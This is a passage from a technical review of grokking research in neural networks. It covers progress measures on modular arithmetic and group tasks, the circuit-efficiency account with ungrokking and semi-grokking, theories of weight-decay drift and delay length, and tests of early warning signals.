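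Neither version of the measures works for every network. Zhong and colleagues varied the width and attention strength of one-layer transformers, and only 34 percent of those that reached perfect validation accuracy had circular embeddings. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that clock and pizza networks share a more abstract algorithm, in which neurons respond to roughly evenly spaced numbers. A measure based on that algorithm might work for both.

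### The cost of each new measure

Researchers developed each of these measures by first working out what a particular network does. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) notes that the measures for sparse parity, modular addition and group composition all exploit the algebraic structure of their tasks. For group composition, researchers already had a well-developed mathematical theory, a complete list of possible inputs and a network with one hidden layer. They still reached conflicting explanations, and Stander and colleagues report that finding out why required "extensive effort". Furuta and colleagues studied many more operations but could not derive the exact algorithm for most of them.

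The analysis doesn't always produce an early signal either. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) adapted restricted loss to the task of deciding whether two numbers have the same parity. Restricted loss fell only about 50 epochs before test loss did.

Jeong and colleagues avoid part of this work by computing the relevant part of the network before training. From a group's multiplication table, they calculate the smallest set of representations that can distinguish all its elements. For $S_5$ this leaves two candidates, each occupying 16 of the 120 dimensions in which an embedding can vary. Their measure is the share of the embedding's squared size that lies in the chosen subspace. In 20 ordinary runs, it rose from about 0.13 at the start to a median of 0.55 when the network generalized and 0.91 at the end. When they confined the embedding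 to the subspace from the start, the median time to generalization fell from 64,050 steps to 150, which is strong evidence that they had identified the right subspace.

The same calculation works for three other tasks built from group multiplication, such as computing $aba^{-1}$. But it requires the network to receive the group elements directly. If an ordinary encoder processes the inputs first, the computed subspace is no more informative than a random one of the same size. For tasks without algebraic structure, the subspace is undefined.

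## Why does the network give up the memorized solution?

Once a network has memorized its training pairs, it answers them all correctly, so it isn't obvious why more training should replace the memorized solution. The leading explanation is that the generalizing circuit produces the same answers with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually shifts the network toward it. Nanda and colleagues suggested this, and *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) developed it into a theory with testable predictions.

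The central quantity is circuit efficiency, the size of the logits a circuit produces for a given total size of weights. When a network already gets every training pair right, larger logits lower its cross-entropy loss and smaller weights lower its decay penalty, so a more efficient circuit reaches a lower total loss.

Varma and colleagues argue that three conditions are enough to produce grokking. The network can fit the training data with either a memorizing circuit or a generalizing one, the generalizing circuit is more efficient, and training strengthens it more slowly, so the memorizing circuit dominates at first.

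### A simulation with two lookup tables

To check that these ingredients are sufficient, Varma and colleagues built a simulation that contains only them. It is the two-circuit example used earlier to illustrate restricted and excluded loss, with each circuit a fixed lookup table. Training now sets the weights on the two tables, $w_G$ and $w_M$.

With 113 possible answers, the quantity that training minimizes is

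$$\log\bigl(1 + 112e^{-(w_G+w_M)}\bigr) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\Bigl(P_G^2\,w_G^{2/\kappa} + P_M^2\,w_M^{2/\kappa}\Bigr).$$

The first term is the loss on the training pairs, and the second is the decay penalty, with strength $\alpha$. $P_G$ and $P_M$ are the sizes of the weights that each circuit needs to produce a logit of 1, so a smaller value means a more efficient circuit. Multiplying all of a circuit's weights by $c$ multiplies its logits by $c^\kappa$. In the main simulation, $P_G = 1$, $P_M = 2$ and $\kappa = 1.2$.

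Varma and colleagues control the speed of learning by making each strength the product of two trainable numbers. The product grows at a rate proportional to the sum of the two numbers' squares. The memorizing pair starts at 0 and 1 and the generalizing pair at 0 and 0.005, so the generalizing strength initially grows 40,000 times more slowly.

The loss on the training pairs depends only on the sum $w_G + w_M$, so an increase in either strength lowers it equally. The memorizing strength grows first and stops when the decay penalty cancels this benefit. The generalizing strength is still tiny and has almost no penalty, so it keeps growing. As the sum rises, the benefit of raising it further shrinks until the penalty on the memorizing strength outweighs it, and the memorizing strength declines.

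Varma and colleagues also removed two of the ingredients in turn:

| Simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| All three ingredients | the generalizing circuit starts to grow noticeably by step 2,500 and test loss falls late |
| Generalizing circuit less efficient ($P_G = 4$) | the generalizing circuit never grows and test loss stays high |
| Both circuits learned at the same speed | test loss falls along with training loss, with no delay |

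Varma and colleagues prove that if $\kappa$ is below 2, the best solution keeps some of each circuit, with strengths proportional to $P^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$. For the simulation's values, this exponent is $-3$, so the shift should end with the generalizing circuit eight times as strong as the memorizing one. That mixture produces the same training logits as memorizing alone, with a penalty 77 percent smaller. If $\kappa$ is 2 or more, the best solution uses only the most efficient circuit.

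Varma and colleagues designed the simulation to grok, so it shows that the ingredients are sufficient for grokking but not that real networks have them. The evidence that real networks do comes from predictions about dataset size.

### Why memorizing gets costlier with more examples

When a network already fits its training set, adding an example requires extra weight only if the network gets that example wrong. A generalizing circuit answers new examples correctly, so its efficiency should not depend on the number of examples. But a memorizing circuit gets almost all new examples wrong, so its efficiency should fall as the training set grows.

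With only a handful of examples, memorizing them incurs very little weight-decay penalty, and the memorizing circuit is probably more efficient than the generalizing one. The two circuits are equally efficient at some larger dataset size, called the critical size. A network should grok when its dataset is well above this size and keep the memorized solution when it is well below. The strength of weight decay should not affect the critical size, because it multiplies the penalty on both circuits by the same factor.

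This gives four predictions, which Varma and colleagues tested mainly on the familiar one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113.

To test how efficiency depends on dataset size, they needed networks that contained only one circuit. To get memorizing networks, they trained on random labels, which no general rule can predict. To get generalizing networks, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks in which waves in $a+b$ made up over 95 percent of the size of the logits. They varied the weight decay, the seed and the number of examples, and compared how large the weights had to be to produce a given logit. Memorizing networks needed larger weights when they had more examples, while generalizing networks needed weights of about the same size for every dataset.

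The results varied a lot between seeds, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones. Varma and colleagues suggest that the generalizing circuit's efficiency depends on which key frequencies it uses. The critical size is therefore an average over runs, and any single run can differ from it.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

One prediction is that grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training them on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs. When the subset was small enough, the networks went back to memorizing. Their accuracy on the removed pairs fell, in many runs to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100 percent. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking.

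Final test accuracy drops abruptly when the subset falls below a certain size. The accuracy curves for different weight decays almost coincide, as the theory predicts. Ungrokking also occurred in the same experiment on nine other tasks, including other modular operations and permutations. For most of these tasks, the subset size at which accuracy dropped did not depend on weight decay.

Networks can forget an old task when they train on a new one, but in ungrokking the networks only lost some of their old examples and saw no new examples or labels. Ungrokking is the best evidence for the efficiency account, since few other theories would have led researchers to look for a sharp threshold that doesn't depend on weight decay.

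Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong, and a network might settle on a mixture with middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050. At least six clearly showed semi-grokking, including one with a test accuracy of 83 percent. These results support the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it.

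Many other runs paused at a middling accuracy and then generalized fully. One network trained on 1,532 pairs reached 55 percent accuracy after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Its weights then suddenly shrank, and its accuracy rose to 100 percent. Varma and colleagues speculate that training had found an even more efficient generalizing circuit that took longer to learn.

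These waits may explain why the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on 20 percent of the pairs had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. Those networks had 2,554 training pairs, well above the range in which semi-grokking occurred, so they probably needed more time.

The theorem about mixtures may explain why pauses were more common than permanent mixtures. In a one-layer transformer, a logit depends on a product of at least four weight matrices, so $\kappa$ should be 4 or more. Any mixture should then be temporary, and the network should eventually use only the most efficient circuit. This inference is rough, because real circuits share weights, unlike those in the simulation.

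The critical size also depends on a network's history. One semi-grokking run reached about 70 percent accuracy with about 2,000 examples, while networks that had already generalized kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification. Which circuits a network finds depends on where training starts, and different circuits have different critical sizes.

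### How they measured circuit strength

Varma and colleagues also tried to follow both circuits inside one network. They treat the logits for every input pair and every answer as one long vector and project it onto the 56 patterns $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, one per frequency. They take this projection as the generalizing circuit's output and the remainder as the memorizing circuit's. They measure each circuit's strength by the logit its part gives to the right answer.

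This method keeps all 56 frequencies, so it doesn't require identifying the key ones, as restricted loss does. But by the leak formula derived earlier, a lookup table that covers 30 percent of the pairs then leaks about 30 percent of its logit into the generalizing side, compared with 2.7 percent when only five key frequencies are kept. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the measure overstates the generalizing circuit and understates the memorizing one. It also ignores the logits of wrong answers, although the loss depends on the gap between those and the logit of the right answer. They used the measure for early exploration and some supplementary results, so these flaws have little effect on the ungrokking and semi-grokking results, which depend only on accuracy.

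### Sparse and dense subnetworks

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) found a similar switch between solutions in a task that doesn't involve waves or frequencies. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on a fixed set of 1,000 examples of sparse parity, where the answer is the parity of three secret bits out of 40. At each stage of training, they removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights until removing any more would have changed a prediction. The remaining neurons formed the active subnetwork.

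The active subnetwork was large before generalization, then shrank by orders of magnitude as test accuracy jumped. It ended with six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two. These sizes match two known constructions for computing the parity of three bits. One uses eight neurons, each detecting one combination of bits, and a modified version needs only six.

The neurons of the final subnetwork had about the same average weights as the rest until shortly before the jump. Their weights then grew rapidly while those of most other neurons decayed. So the total weight can fall even while the weights of the few neurons that matter are growing.

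Measuring the size of the active subnetwork requires neither test data nor knowledge of the algorithm, but the size is a poor early warning because it changes together with test accuracy.

Merrill and colleagues also found that a transformer trained on modular addition learns that $a+b$ equals $b+a$ before it groks. Its test accuracy at that stage matched the share of test pairs whose swapped version was in the training set. On division, where the order matters, test accuracy before grokking was near zero. A memorizing circuit that uses this symmetry stores fewer separate answers, so it should be more efficient than a plain lookup table.

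Wrong labels test whether the two kinds of circuit can coexist permanently, because a generalizing circuit cannot fit them. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks on arithmetic with some wrong labels and found that networks with fewer wrong labels grokked sooner, with each of three optimizers. This fits the efficiency account, since every wrong label raises the generalizing circuit's loss and so reduces the benefit of strengthening it. Stronger weight decay also sped up grokking with AdamW and Muon, but not clearly with Adam.

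Network size also matters, according to *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which treats grokking as a race between the time needed to memorize and the time needed to generalize. If so, grokking should first appear at the model size where the two times are equal. A sweep over six moduli and seven weight decays gave mixed results. The predicted and observed sizes could both be determined in only 19 of the 42 combinations. At a weight decay of 0.3, they ranked all six moduli in the same order. Over the whole sweep, though, the predicted size added no significant information to a prediction based on the modulus and weight decay.

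### Grokking without weight decay

The efficiency account relies on weight decay, and there is good evidence that smaller weights are associated with generalization. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks that grokked ended with weight norms (the square root of the sum of squared weights) between 13.1 and 26.7, while those that only memorized ended between 35.6 and 150. But Power and colleagues' division network grokked without weight decay, and other networks have since done the same.

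Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation and concede that it leaves the account incomplete. They speculate that gradient descent has a built-in tendency to favor efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to it. That would explain why grokking slows as weight decay gets weaker but doesn't always disappear without it.

This tendency has a theoretical basis. With cross-entropy loss, gradient descent slowly approaches a maximum-margin solution, in which the correct answer's score exceeds the others by as much as possible for a given weight size. That is close to the definition of an efficient circuit. Bertolotti and Cazzola note that networks have also grokked with other loss functions, which this argument doesn't cover.

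In experiments by Golechha, networks grokked under negative regularization, which pushes weights to grow. This contradicts the simple claim that networks generalize because their weights shrink, but it doesn't directly contradict circuit efficiency, which concerns the logits a circuit produces per unit of weight.

Very long runs pose a more serious problem for the reply. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports networks that grokked without weight decay and then lost the ability to generalize after about 10 million steps. Unlike in ungrokking, the training set never changed. According to the paper, circuit efficiency doesn't predict the collapse because the theory assumes weight decay. But if gradient descent favored efficient circuits by itself, as Varma and colleagues speculate, the generalizing circuit should have survived.

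*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that weight decay drives a network's compression after grokking, not generalization itself. In a network trained on Dyck sequences, which are strings of balanced brackets, removing weight decay after grokking lowered accuracy by only 0.009. This shows that the network doesn't need weight decay to keep its solution, but the intervention came too late to show how the network found it.

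### Other penalties, rounding errors and lazy training

Weight decay is only one way to penalize a network. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern of fast fitting and slow improvement with penalties that favor sparse or low-rank solutions. (A low-rank table is one that a few row and column patterns can generate.) In their analysis, whichever penalty is used drives the slow phase.

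This seems to conflict with the runs described earlier, in which an L1 penalty, which favors sparse weights, produced no grokking on modular addition. Both results can hold if the penalty has to suit the task. A sparsity penalty helps when the right solution has few nonzero weights, but the Fourier algorithm spreads its computation over hundreds of neurons. Kur and colleagues study this in linear regression. When the true solution is sparse and the penalty favors sparsity, solutions that fit the data exactly are much more accurate than those that fit it almost exactly. The gain from fitting exactly is smaller with an ordinary squared penalty.

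The efficiency explanation is compatible with these results because Varma and colleagues prove their theorem for a family of penalties. The drawback is that a circuit's efficiency then depends on which penalty measures the size of its weights, so nobody can say which circuit is more efficient without first specifying the penalty.

Another explanation involves rounding errors like those behind some slingshots. As Bertolotti and Cazzola describe it, a network that has fitted its data keeps scaling up its logits until the computer rounds away the small terms in the softmax. The gradient then vanishes and learning stops. A version of the softmax that avoids this rounding helps the network generalize, as does a rule that removes the part of each update that only scales the logits. Higher numerical precision has a similar effect.

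This explains why some networks without weight decay stay stuck, because weight decay also keeps the logits from growing too large. It explains much less about why a network that isn't stuck ends up with the generalizing circuit, so the two accounts cover different parts of the problem.

A third group of researchers explains the delay by describing grokking as the transition from lazy to rich training. In lazy training, the weights stay so close to their starting values that the network acts like a linear model with fixed features. In rich training, the network learns new features. Boursier and colleagues credit this idea to Lyu and colleagues (2023) and Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024).

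The main evidence is that Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues could lengthen or shorten the delay by rescaling the network's outputs, which makes training more or less lazy. Bertolotti and Cazzola also cite a result that lazy networks fail at modular addition unless trained on nearly all the pairs. They conclude that little evidence contradicts this account, but that it offers limited insight into what drives generalization after lazy training ends.

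The accounts complement each other on this point, because lazy training could explain why the network memorizes first. Varma and colleagues' theory assumes that training strengthens the generalizing circuit slowly, and they list the reason among their open questions.

### What sets the length of the delay

The efficiency account predicts which circuit the network should end up using, but not how long the switch will take. Several newer theories address the timing by treating the switch as a slow movement toward smaller weights.

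Musat considers a model that predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and trains on a single example, $1 + 1 = 2$. The training loss is zero whenever $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, but the model adds correctly on all inputs only if both weights are 1. Training starts at $(-1, 1)$. The loss pushes both weights up equally, and within ten steps the model is near $(0, 2)$, where it fits the example but gets other sums wrong.

From then on, only weight decay matters. If the weights are $1-d$ and $1+d$, their sum stays at 2 and the sum of their squares is $2 + 2d^2$, so weight decay pushes $d$ toward zero. The error on a new input is $d(x_2 - x_1)$, which shrinks as $d$ does. Since $d$ decays exponentially at a rate proportional to the weight decay, halving the weight decay doubles the delay.

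Musat's theorem extends this to networks with many weights. Near the surface of weight settings with zero training loss, the loss gradient pushes the weights almost straight toward the surface. This keeps the weights close to the surface while weight decay moves them along it, in the direction that shrinks them fastest. In small networks that learned modular addition, the weight updates matched this direction best during the grokking stage.

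Boursier and colleagues illustrate their similar result with a 20-by-20 table built from only three patterns. Their model sees half the entries and quickly fits them using many patterns. Later, at a time set by the weight decay, all but three patterns fade and the model recovers the missing entries.

Both theories show that the weights shrink, but they do not guarantee that the test loss will fall as a result. The proof by Boursier and colleagues also does not apply to the modular addition network, which separates its training data perfectly under cross-entropy loss. The proof excludes such classifiers because their weights would grow forever without weight decay.

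Truong and colleagues offer a formula for the delay:

$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}.$$

$T_{\text{mem}}$ and $T_{\text{grok}}$ are the steps at which the network memorizes and generalizes, and $V_{\text{mem}}$ and $V_{\text{post}}$ are the sums of squared weights at those steps. The rate $\gamma$ is about the learning rate times the weight decay, or somewhat more with AdamW. The delay is the time the sum takes to shrink exponentially from $V_{\text{mem}}$ to $V_{\text{post}}$ at rate $\gamma$.

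The formula predicts the delay fairly well. For addition modulo 97, it predicted an average delay of 1,251 steps over ten seeds, compared with 1,000 measured. Across 49 runs with seven moduli, the predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. The formula also explains why the delay, surprisingly, fell from 2,086 steps at modulus 53 to 585 at modulus 127, since the gap between the two totals narrowed.

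The results for different weight decays show where the formula applies:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Squared weights after memorizing | Squared weights later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,648 | 266 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 599 | 602 |

At a weight decay of 2, the weights never become large, so there is no gap to close. The zero at 0.01 is less informative because the formula implies a delay of more than 100,000 steps there, and Truong and colleagues stopped those runs after 15,000.

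Even in the middle range, the fit is only approximate. Between weight decays of 0.1 and 1, the measured delay changed by a factor of about 12, while the formula gives about 8.5. The fit is worse for the learning rate. Reducing it by a factor of 20 should have made grokking take about 20 times as long, but it took about 120 times as long.

Truong and colleagues measure the total weight size of both solutions, so their formula doesn't explain why the generalizing solution has smaller weights. The derivation also assumes that test loss is higher when a network's weights are well above their final size, which links the delay to total weight size from the outset.

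In all 15 of their sparse parity runs, the networks generalized no later than they memorized, and the networks' final weights were larger than their weights at memorization. The formula correctly implies no delay in that case. Merrill and colleagues did see a delay on sparse parity, with a different optimizer and a weight decay 100 times weaker. Grokking therefore depends on the training setup as well as the task.

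The lazy-training theory gives a similar formula. According to Bertolotti and Cazzola, under certain conditions a network stays lazy for a time proportional to $\log(\alpha)/\lambda$, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the starting weights and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. Both formulas divide the logarithm of a size by the rate of shrinking, so we can't distinguish the two theories by measuring how the delay changes with weight decay.

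A complete theory would include a proof that the network fits its data early, generalizes badly for a long time, and then improves. Kur and colleagues credit Xu and colleagues (2026) with such a proof, but only for linear regression with a squared penalty. Nobody has one for the transformer that adds modulo 113.

### A contest or a drift?

The evidence suggests that the network gives up the memorized solution through a single drift toward smaller weights, in which the two circuits affect each other mainly through the loss they share. In the simulation, the memorizing circuit shrinks because the generalizing circuit has already lowered the loss, which leaves a smaller gradient to offset weight decay. The term "competition" can therefore be misleading, since it suggests that the circuits directly oppose each other.

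In one run that Varma and colleagues measured, the logits of both circuits rose between steps 200 and 1,500 while the total size of the weights fell. Training was making the whole network more efficient, perhaps by removing weights that neither circuit used. The memorizing logit declined only later. The measure of circuit strength is flawed, so the exact values are uncertain, but both logits could not have risen while the weights shrank if one circuit could grow only at the other's expense.

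The drift also explains ungrokking. With fewer training examples, more weight settings fit the data, and some of them have smaller weights than the generalizing solution, so the network drifts toward those instead. The strength of the weight decay changes how fast the network moves but, as long as the decay is weak, hardly changes where it ends up, so the ungrokking curves for different weight decays coincide.

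The drift does not necessarily lead to the smallest possible weights. Boursier and colleagues prove only that it approaches points where no small move along the surface can shrink the weights further. A network can stop at such a point or stay near one for a long time, which would explain why semi-grokking can pause for millions of epochs and why networks with different histories have different critical sizes.

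The explanation still needs circuits. The drift theories predict that the weights will shrink, but not that the resulting network will add correctly, or at what number of training examples it will stop doing so. Predicting these requires knowing which solutions are available and how much weight each one needs.

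## Does an early signal predict or explain the jump?

Restricted loss fell before test loss in all five of the main networks that Nanda and colleagues trained, so it meets the requirement that a progress measure change before the jump. To predict the jump, a signal must also show when a particular run will generalize, and to explain the jump, it must measure something that helps cause it.

Nanda and colleagues do not claim to predict the jump. They write that they "lack a general notion of criticality", meaning they can track restricted loss as it falls but do not know how far it must fall before test performance changes.

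There may be no such level. In the two-circuit example used earlier, restricted loss depends only on the strength of the generalizing circuit, $g$, and equals 0.10 whenever $g = 7$. With $g$ at 7, test accuracy is zero if the memorizing circuit's strength, $m$, is 9, but 100 percent if $m$ is 5. A predictor would have to track both circuits. Excluded loss tracks the memorizing circuit only on the training pairs, and in the main run it leveled off before test loss began to drop.

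### One set of activations in three orders

Sivasankar (2026), in *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, proposes a signal that does not need the key frequencies of the finished network. It measures how far the neurons in a layer agree on one frequency. For each neuron, Sivasankar averages the activation over all input pairs that have the same answer. For multiplication modulo 97, this gives a profile of 96 numbers, one for each nonzero answer. A Fourier transform then finds the strongest of the 48 possible frequencies in that profile. If $q$ is the share of neurons that have the most popular frequency as their strongest, the synchronization score is

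$$\frac{q - 1/48}{1 - 1/48},$$

which is 0 when the neurons agree no more than chance and 1 when they all agree. The network counts as synchronized when the score passes 0.50, which takes about 51 percent of the neurons.

The score suits networks in which one frequency dominates the layer. Nanda and colleagues' main network uses five frequencies. If its neurons were split evenly among them, the score would be only 0.19, even if the circuit were complete.

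A Fourier transform needs the answers in some order, and the right order depends on the task. Addition uses the usual numerical order, while multiplication uses the order of the powers of a suitable number, called the discrete-logarithm order. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Multiplying two numbers corresponds to adding their positions in this list, counting from zero. The numbers 2 and 6 are at positions 2 and 3, and position 5 holds their product, 5, which is 12 modulo 7. Waves that are spread over all frequencies in numerical order therefore show up as clear peaks in discrete-logarithm order.

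Sivasankar trained 20 two-layer transformers on multiplication at each of three moduli, 59, 97 and 113, and read the same neuron profiles in discrete-logarithm order, in natural order and in random orders. Since only the order differs, the network can't explain a difference between the readings. The discrete-logarithm reading crossed the threshold first in all 60 networks, and in 59 when the score had to stay above the threshold for 500 steps.

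The wrong order can hide the early signal completely. At modulus 113, the discrete-logarithm reading crossed the threshold before grokking in 15 of 20 runs, while the natural and random readings never did. The first version of Sivasankar's paper made a related mistake by averaging activations over $a+b$ even for multiplication. It found that synchronization came 10,000 steps after grokking and concluded that the early signal was specific to addition.

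### Scores before any training

A fixed threshold favors the discrete-logarithm reading, because even untrained networks score fairly high on it. Sivasankar measured 200 untrained networks for each task and reading. At modulus 97, 95 percent of them scored below 0.24 in discrete-logarithm order and below 0.05 in natural order. From those levels, the discrete-logarithm score has to rise by 0.26 to reach the threshold of 0.50, while the natural-order score has to rise by 0.45. Part of the discrete-logarithm reading's head start could therefore be an artifact of the threshold.

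To check this, Sivasankar set each reading's threshold at its untrained level plus the same rise for every reading, and tried five rises between 0.10 and 0.35. The discrete-logarithm reading still came first in at least 16 of 20 runs for every rise. So the order of the readings is real, although the fixed threshold exaggerates the lead.

The first version of the paper used a different baseline, which shuffled the dominant frequencies among the neurons. Shuffling doesn't change how many neurons share each frequency, so the shuffled score always equals the real one and the test could not detect anything. Random noise is also a poor baseline because it scores much lower than untrained networks. At modulus 97, 95 percent of noise profiles scored below 0.023 in discrete-logarithm order, about a tenth of the untrained networks' level.

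Another easy check is to run the measure on an artificial layer whose correct score is known. For a group with 72 elements, Sivasankar built a layer in which every neuron computes the same frequency. The measure gave it 0.52 instead of 1 because the code counted each wave and its mirror image as two different frequencies, and rounding errors split the neurons between them. Before the correction, the measure showed synchronization preceding grokking in only 6 of 20 networks trained on that group. Afterwards it did so in 17, but in only 10 under the stricter rule.

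### What a lead is worth

Under the stricter rule, synchronization in the discrete-logarithm reading preceded grokking by an average of 1,960 steps at modulus 59, 1,237 at 97 and 405 at 113. All 179 networks that grokked across three multiplication tasks and six groups had memorized their training sets first. In each of these nine tasks, memorization preceded grokking by more steps on average than synchronization did.

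Any measure that changes while a network fits its training data will change before test accuracy jumps, whether or not it has anything to do with the generalizing circuit. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), for example, a measure of Fourier alignment starts at 0.115 in untrained networks and rises to about 0.25 while training accuracy climbs from chance to nearly 100 percent. The networks grok at step 14,260 on average. The rise during memorization is weak evidence of an early circuit, and the further rise during the plateau is better evidence.

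A signal that predicts grokking should come earlier in runs that grok earlier. Within each task, Sivasankar ranked the runs by when the signal appeared and by when they grokked, then compared the rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Over all nine tasks, the correlation was 0.18.

The typical size of the errors shows how little this helps. Someone who ignores the signal can guess the average grokking step for every run. Someone who uses it can add the average gap to each run's synchronization step. In eight of the nine tasks, the second method does worse:

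| Task | Typical error, ignoring the signal | Typical error, using the signal | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication modulo 59 | 613 steps | 1,356 steps | 0.32 |
| Multiplication modulo 97 | 549 | 1,110 | −0.08 |
| Multiplication modulo 113 | 289 | 1,124 | 0.29 |
| Permutations of five objects | 1,142 | 1,518 | 0.53 |
| Symmetries of a 16-sided polygon | 3,377 | 3,267 | 0.17 |

Memorization precedes the jump by longer than the other signals do, but it doesn't distinguish between runs either, because it happened at the same checkpoint in every run of a task.

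Sivasankar suggests that the delay after synchronization depends on how quickly weight decay removes the memorizing solution, and a measure of agreement between neurons does not show that speed. Similarly, knowing $g$ alone is not enough in the two-circuit example.

### A causal claim and its withdrawal

Sivasankar promised causal evidence in the title of the paper's first version. He took a network that was learning addition modulo 97 and had a synchronization score of 0.84 at step 1,000, copied it, and continued training each copy with a different weight decay. With a weight decay of 1, the copy grokked 3,000 steps later. With 2 it took 1,500 steps, and with 3 it took 1,000. Sivasankar concluded that the circuit was complete at step 1,000 and that only the removal of memorized answers remained.

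The current version withdraws the claim. All the copies started with the same synchronization, so the experiment could not test the effect of changing it. The experiment showed that stronger weight decay shortens the remaining wait, which would be true even if synchronization had no effect on grokking. Testing the claim would require copies with different synchronization but the same weight decay.

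The measured neurons also may not matter much. In one addition run, deleting the first layer's neurons lowered accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, while deleting any other component lowered it by at least 88. Their structure may accompany the main computation without implementing it. The paper's current version also no longer relies on the first version's comparison with a form of restricted loss, in which synchronization came first in all nine addition runs.

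### A task where restricted loss gives almost no warning

Restricted loss fell only about 50 epochs before test loss in Lin and Wang's parity-match task, which is a useful test because its rule is simple. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 47 and predicts whether they have the same parity. It has four hidden layers and a single logit, which is positive for "same", and it trains on 267 of the 2,304 possible pairs.

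To adapt restricted and excluded loss, Lin and Wang arrange the logits $L(i,j)$ of all pairs in a 48-by-48 grid. The correct rule is a checkerboard on this grid, $+1$ where the parities match and $-1$ where they differ. With $\bar L$ as the average logit, the strength of the checkerboard is

$$A = \frac{1}{48^2}\sum_{i,j}\bigl(L(i,j) - \bar L\bigr)(-1)^{i+j}.$$

Lin and Wang score the restricted logits, $\bar L + A(-1)^{i+j}$, on the test pairs and the excluded logits, $L(i,j) - A(-1)^{i+j}$, on the training pairs. A single fixed pattern replaces the ten waves used for modular addition, so nobody has to choose key frequencies in hindsight.

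In the four runs examined, restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau. Excluded loss kept falling and rose only around the time of generalization. Two measures modeled on those of Barak and colleagues gave no earlier signal. One, the distance of the weights from their starting values, leveled off early in training. The other, the share of the last hidden layer's activity that follows the checkerboard, stayed near zero until the jump.

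The measure probably did not miss a circuit by being too strict. By the same calculation as for modular addition, a lookup table of 267 pairs would leak $267/2{,}304$, or 11.6 percent, of its logit into the restricted logits. This leak should make restricted loss look better than it should, yet restricted loss still gave no early signal. Either the generalizing circuit forms late in this network, or its early stages do not yet produce a checkerboard pattern in the logits.

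### Brief changes in weight decay

Lin and Wang found an earlier change by disturbing the training instead of measuring the network. Every 25 epochs along the plateau, they save the complete training state, including the optimizer's memory and the random-number generator, and make ten copies. In each copy, they raise or lower weight decay by between 0.05 and 0.25 for 500 epochs, which is 1 to 5 percent of the normal value of 5 in the parity-match task. They then restore the normal value and record how much earlier or later each copy generalizes than the undisturbed run.

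In the example run, the network fits its training data at epoch 375 and reaches 95 percent test accuracy at epoch 9,625. Changing weight decay before about epoch 5,000 shifts the jump in test accuracy in no consistent direction. Starting between epochs 5,000 and 5,500, larger increases in weight decay consistently bring an earlier jump, and larger decreases bring a later one. At that point, test accuracy is still at chance and won't reach 90 percent for roughly another 4,000 epochs.

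The same pattern appears in sparse parity and in addition modulo 67. Lin and Wang analyzed 70 runs and 239,260 disturbed copies in total. They also compared each copy with the undisturbed run by taking the weights of each when it first reached 95 percent test accuracy and computing the test loss along the straight line between them. Early disturbances often led to solutions separated from the undisturbed run's by a barrier of high loss, but after later ones there was almost no barrier. So an early disturbance can send the network to a different solution, while a late one mostly changes how soon it arrives. This fits the slow drift described in the previous section.

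These results come from unusually clean runs. Of 1,000 parity-match networks, 177 reached 95 percent test accuracy by the end of training. Lin and Wang kept the 105 of these that had a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs and a sharp rise, and analyzed the first 30. For sparse parity, 24 of 508 networks qualified. They did not screen the addition runs, and all 16 showed a particularly consistent pattern, so selection is unlikely to have produced the effect. But they did not test the method on networks that never generalize, so they cannot say whether the same order would appear there.

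The method shows that weight decay has a regular causal effect on the timing of the jump long before test accuracy moves, although it does not show which part of the network weight decay acts on. It is not a practical way to forecast the jump, because checking whether the responses are ordered at epoch 5,000 requires training the copies until they generalize, and by then the timing is already known.

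### Total weight size as a clock

If weight decay sets the pace, the size of the weights might show how much time is left. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, test this with a formula close to the delay law described earlier:

$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\log\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star}.$$

Here $V_{\text{mem}}$ is as before, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the weight decay, and $V_\star$ is the sum of squared weights at which the network generalizes. For their one-layer transformer, $\kappa$ is about 0.24 because AdamW shrinks the weights about a quarter as fast as the theory for plain gradient descent implies.

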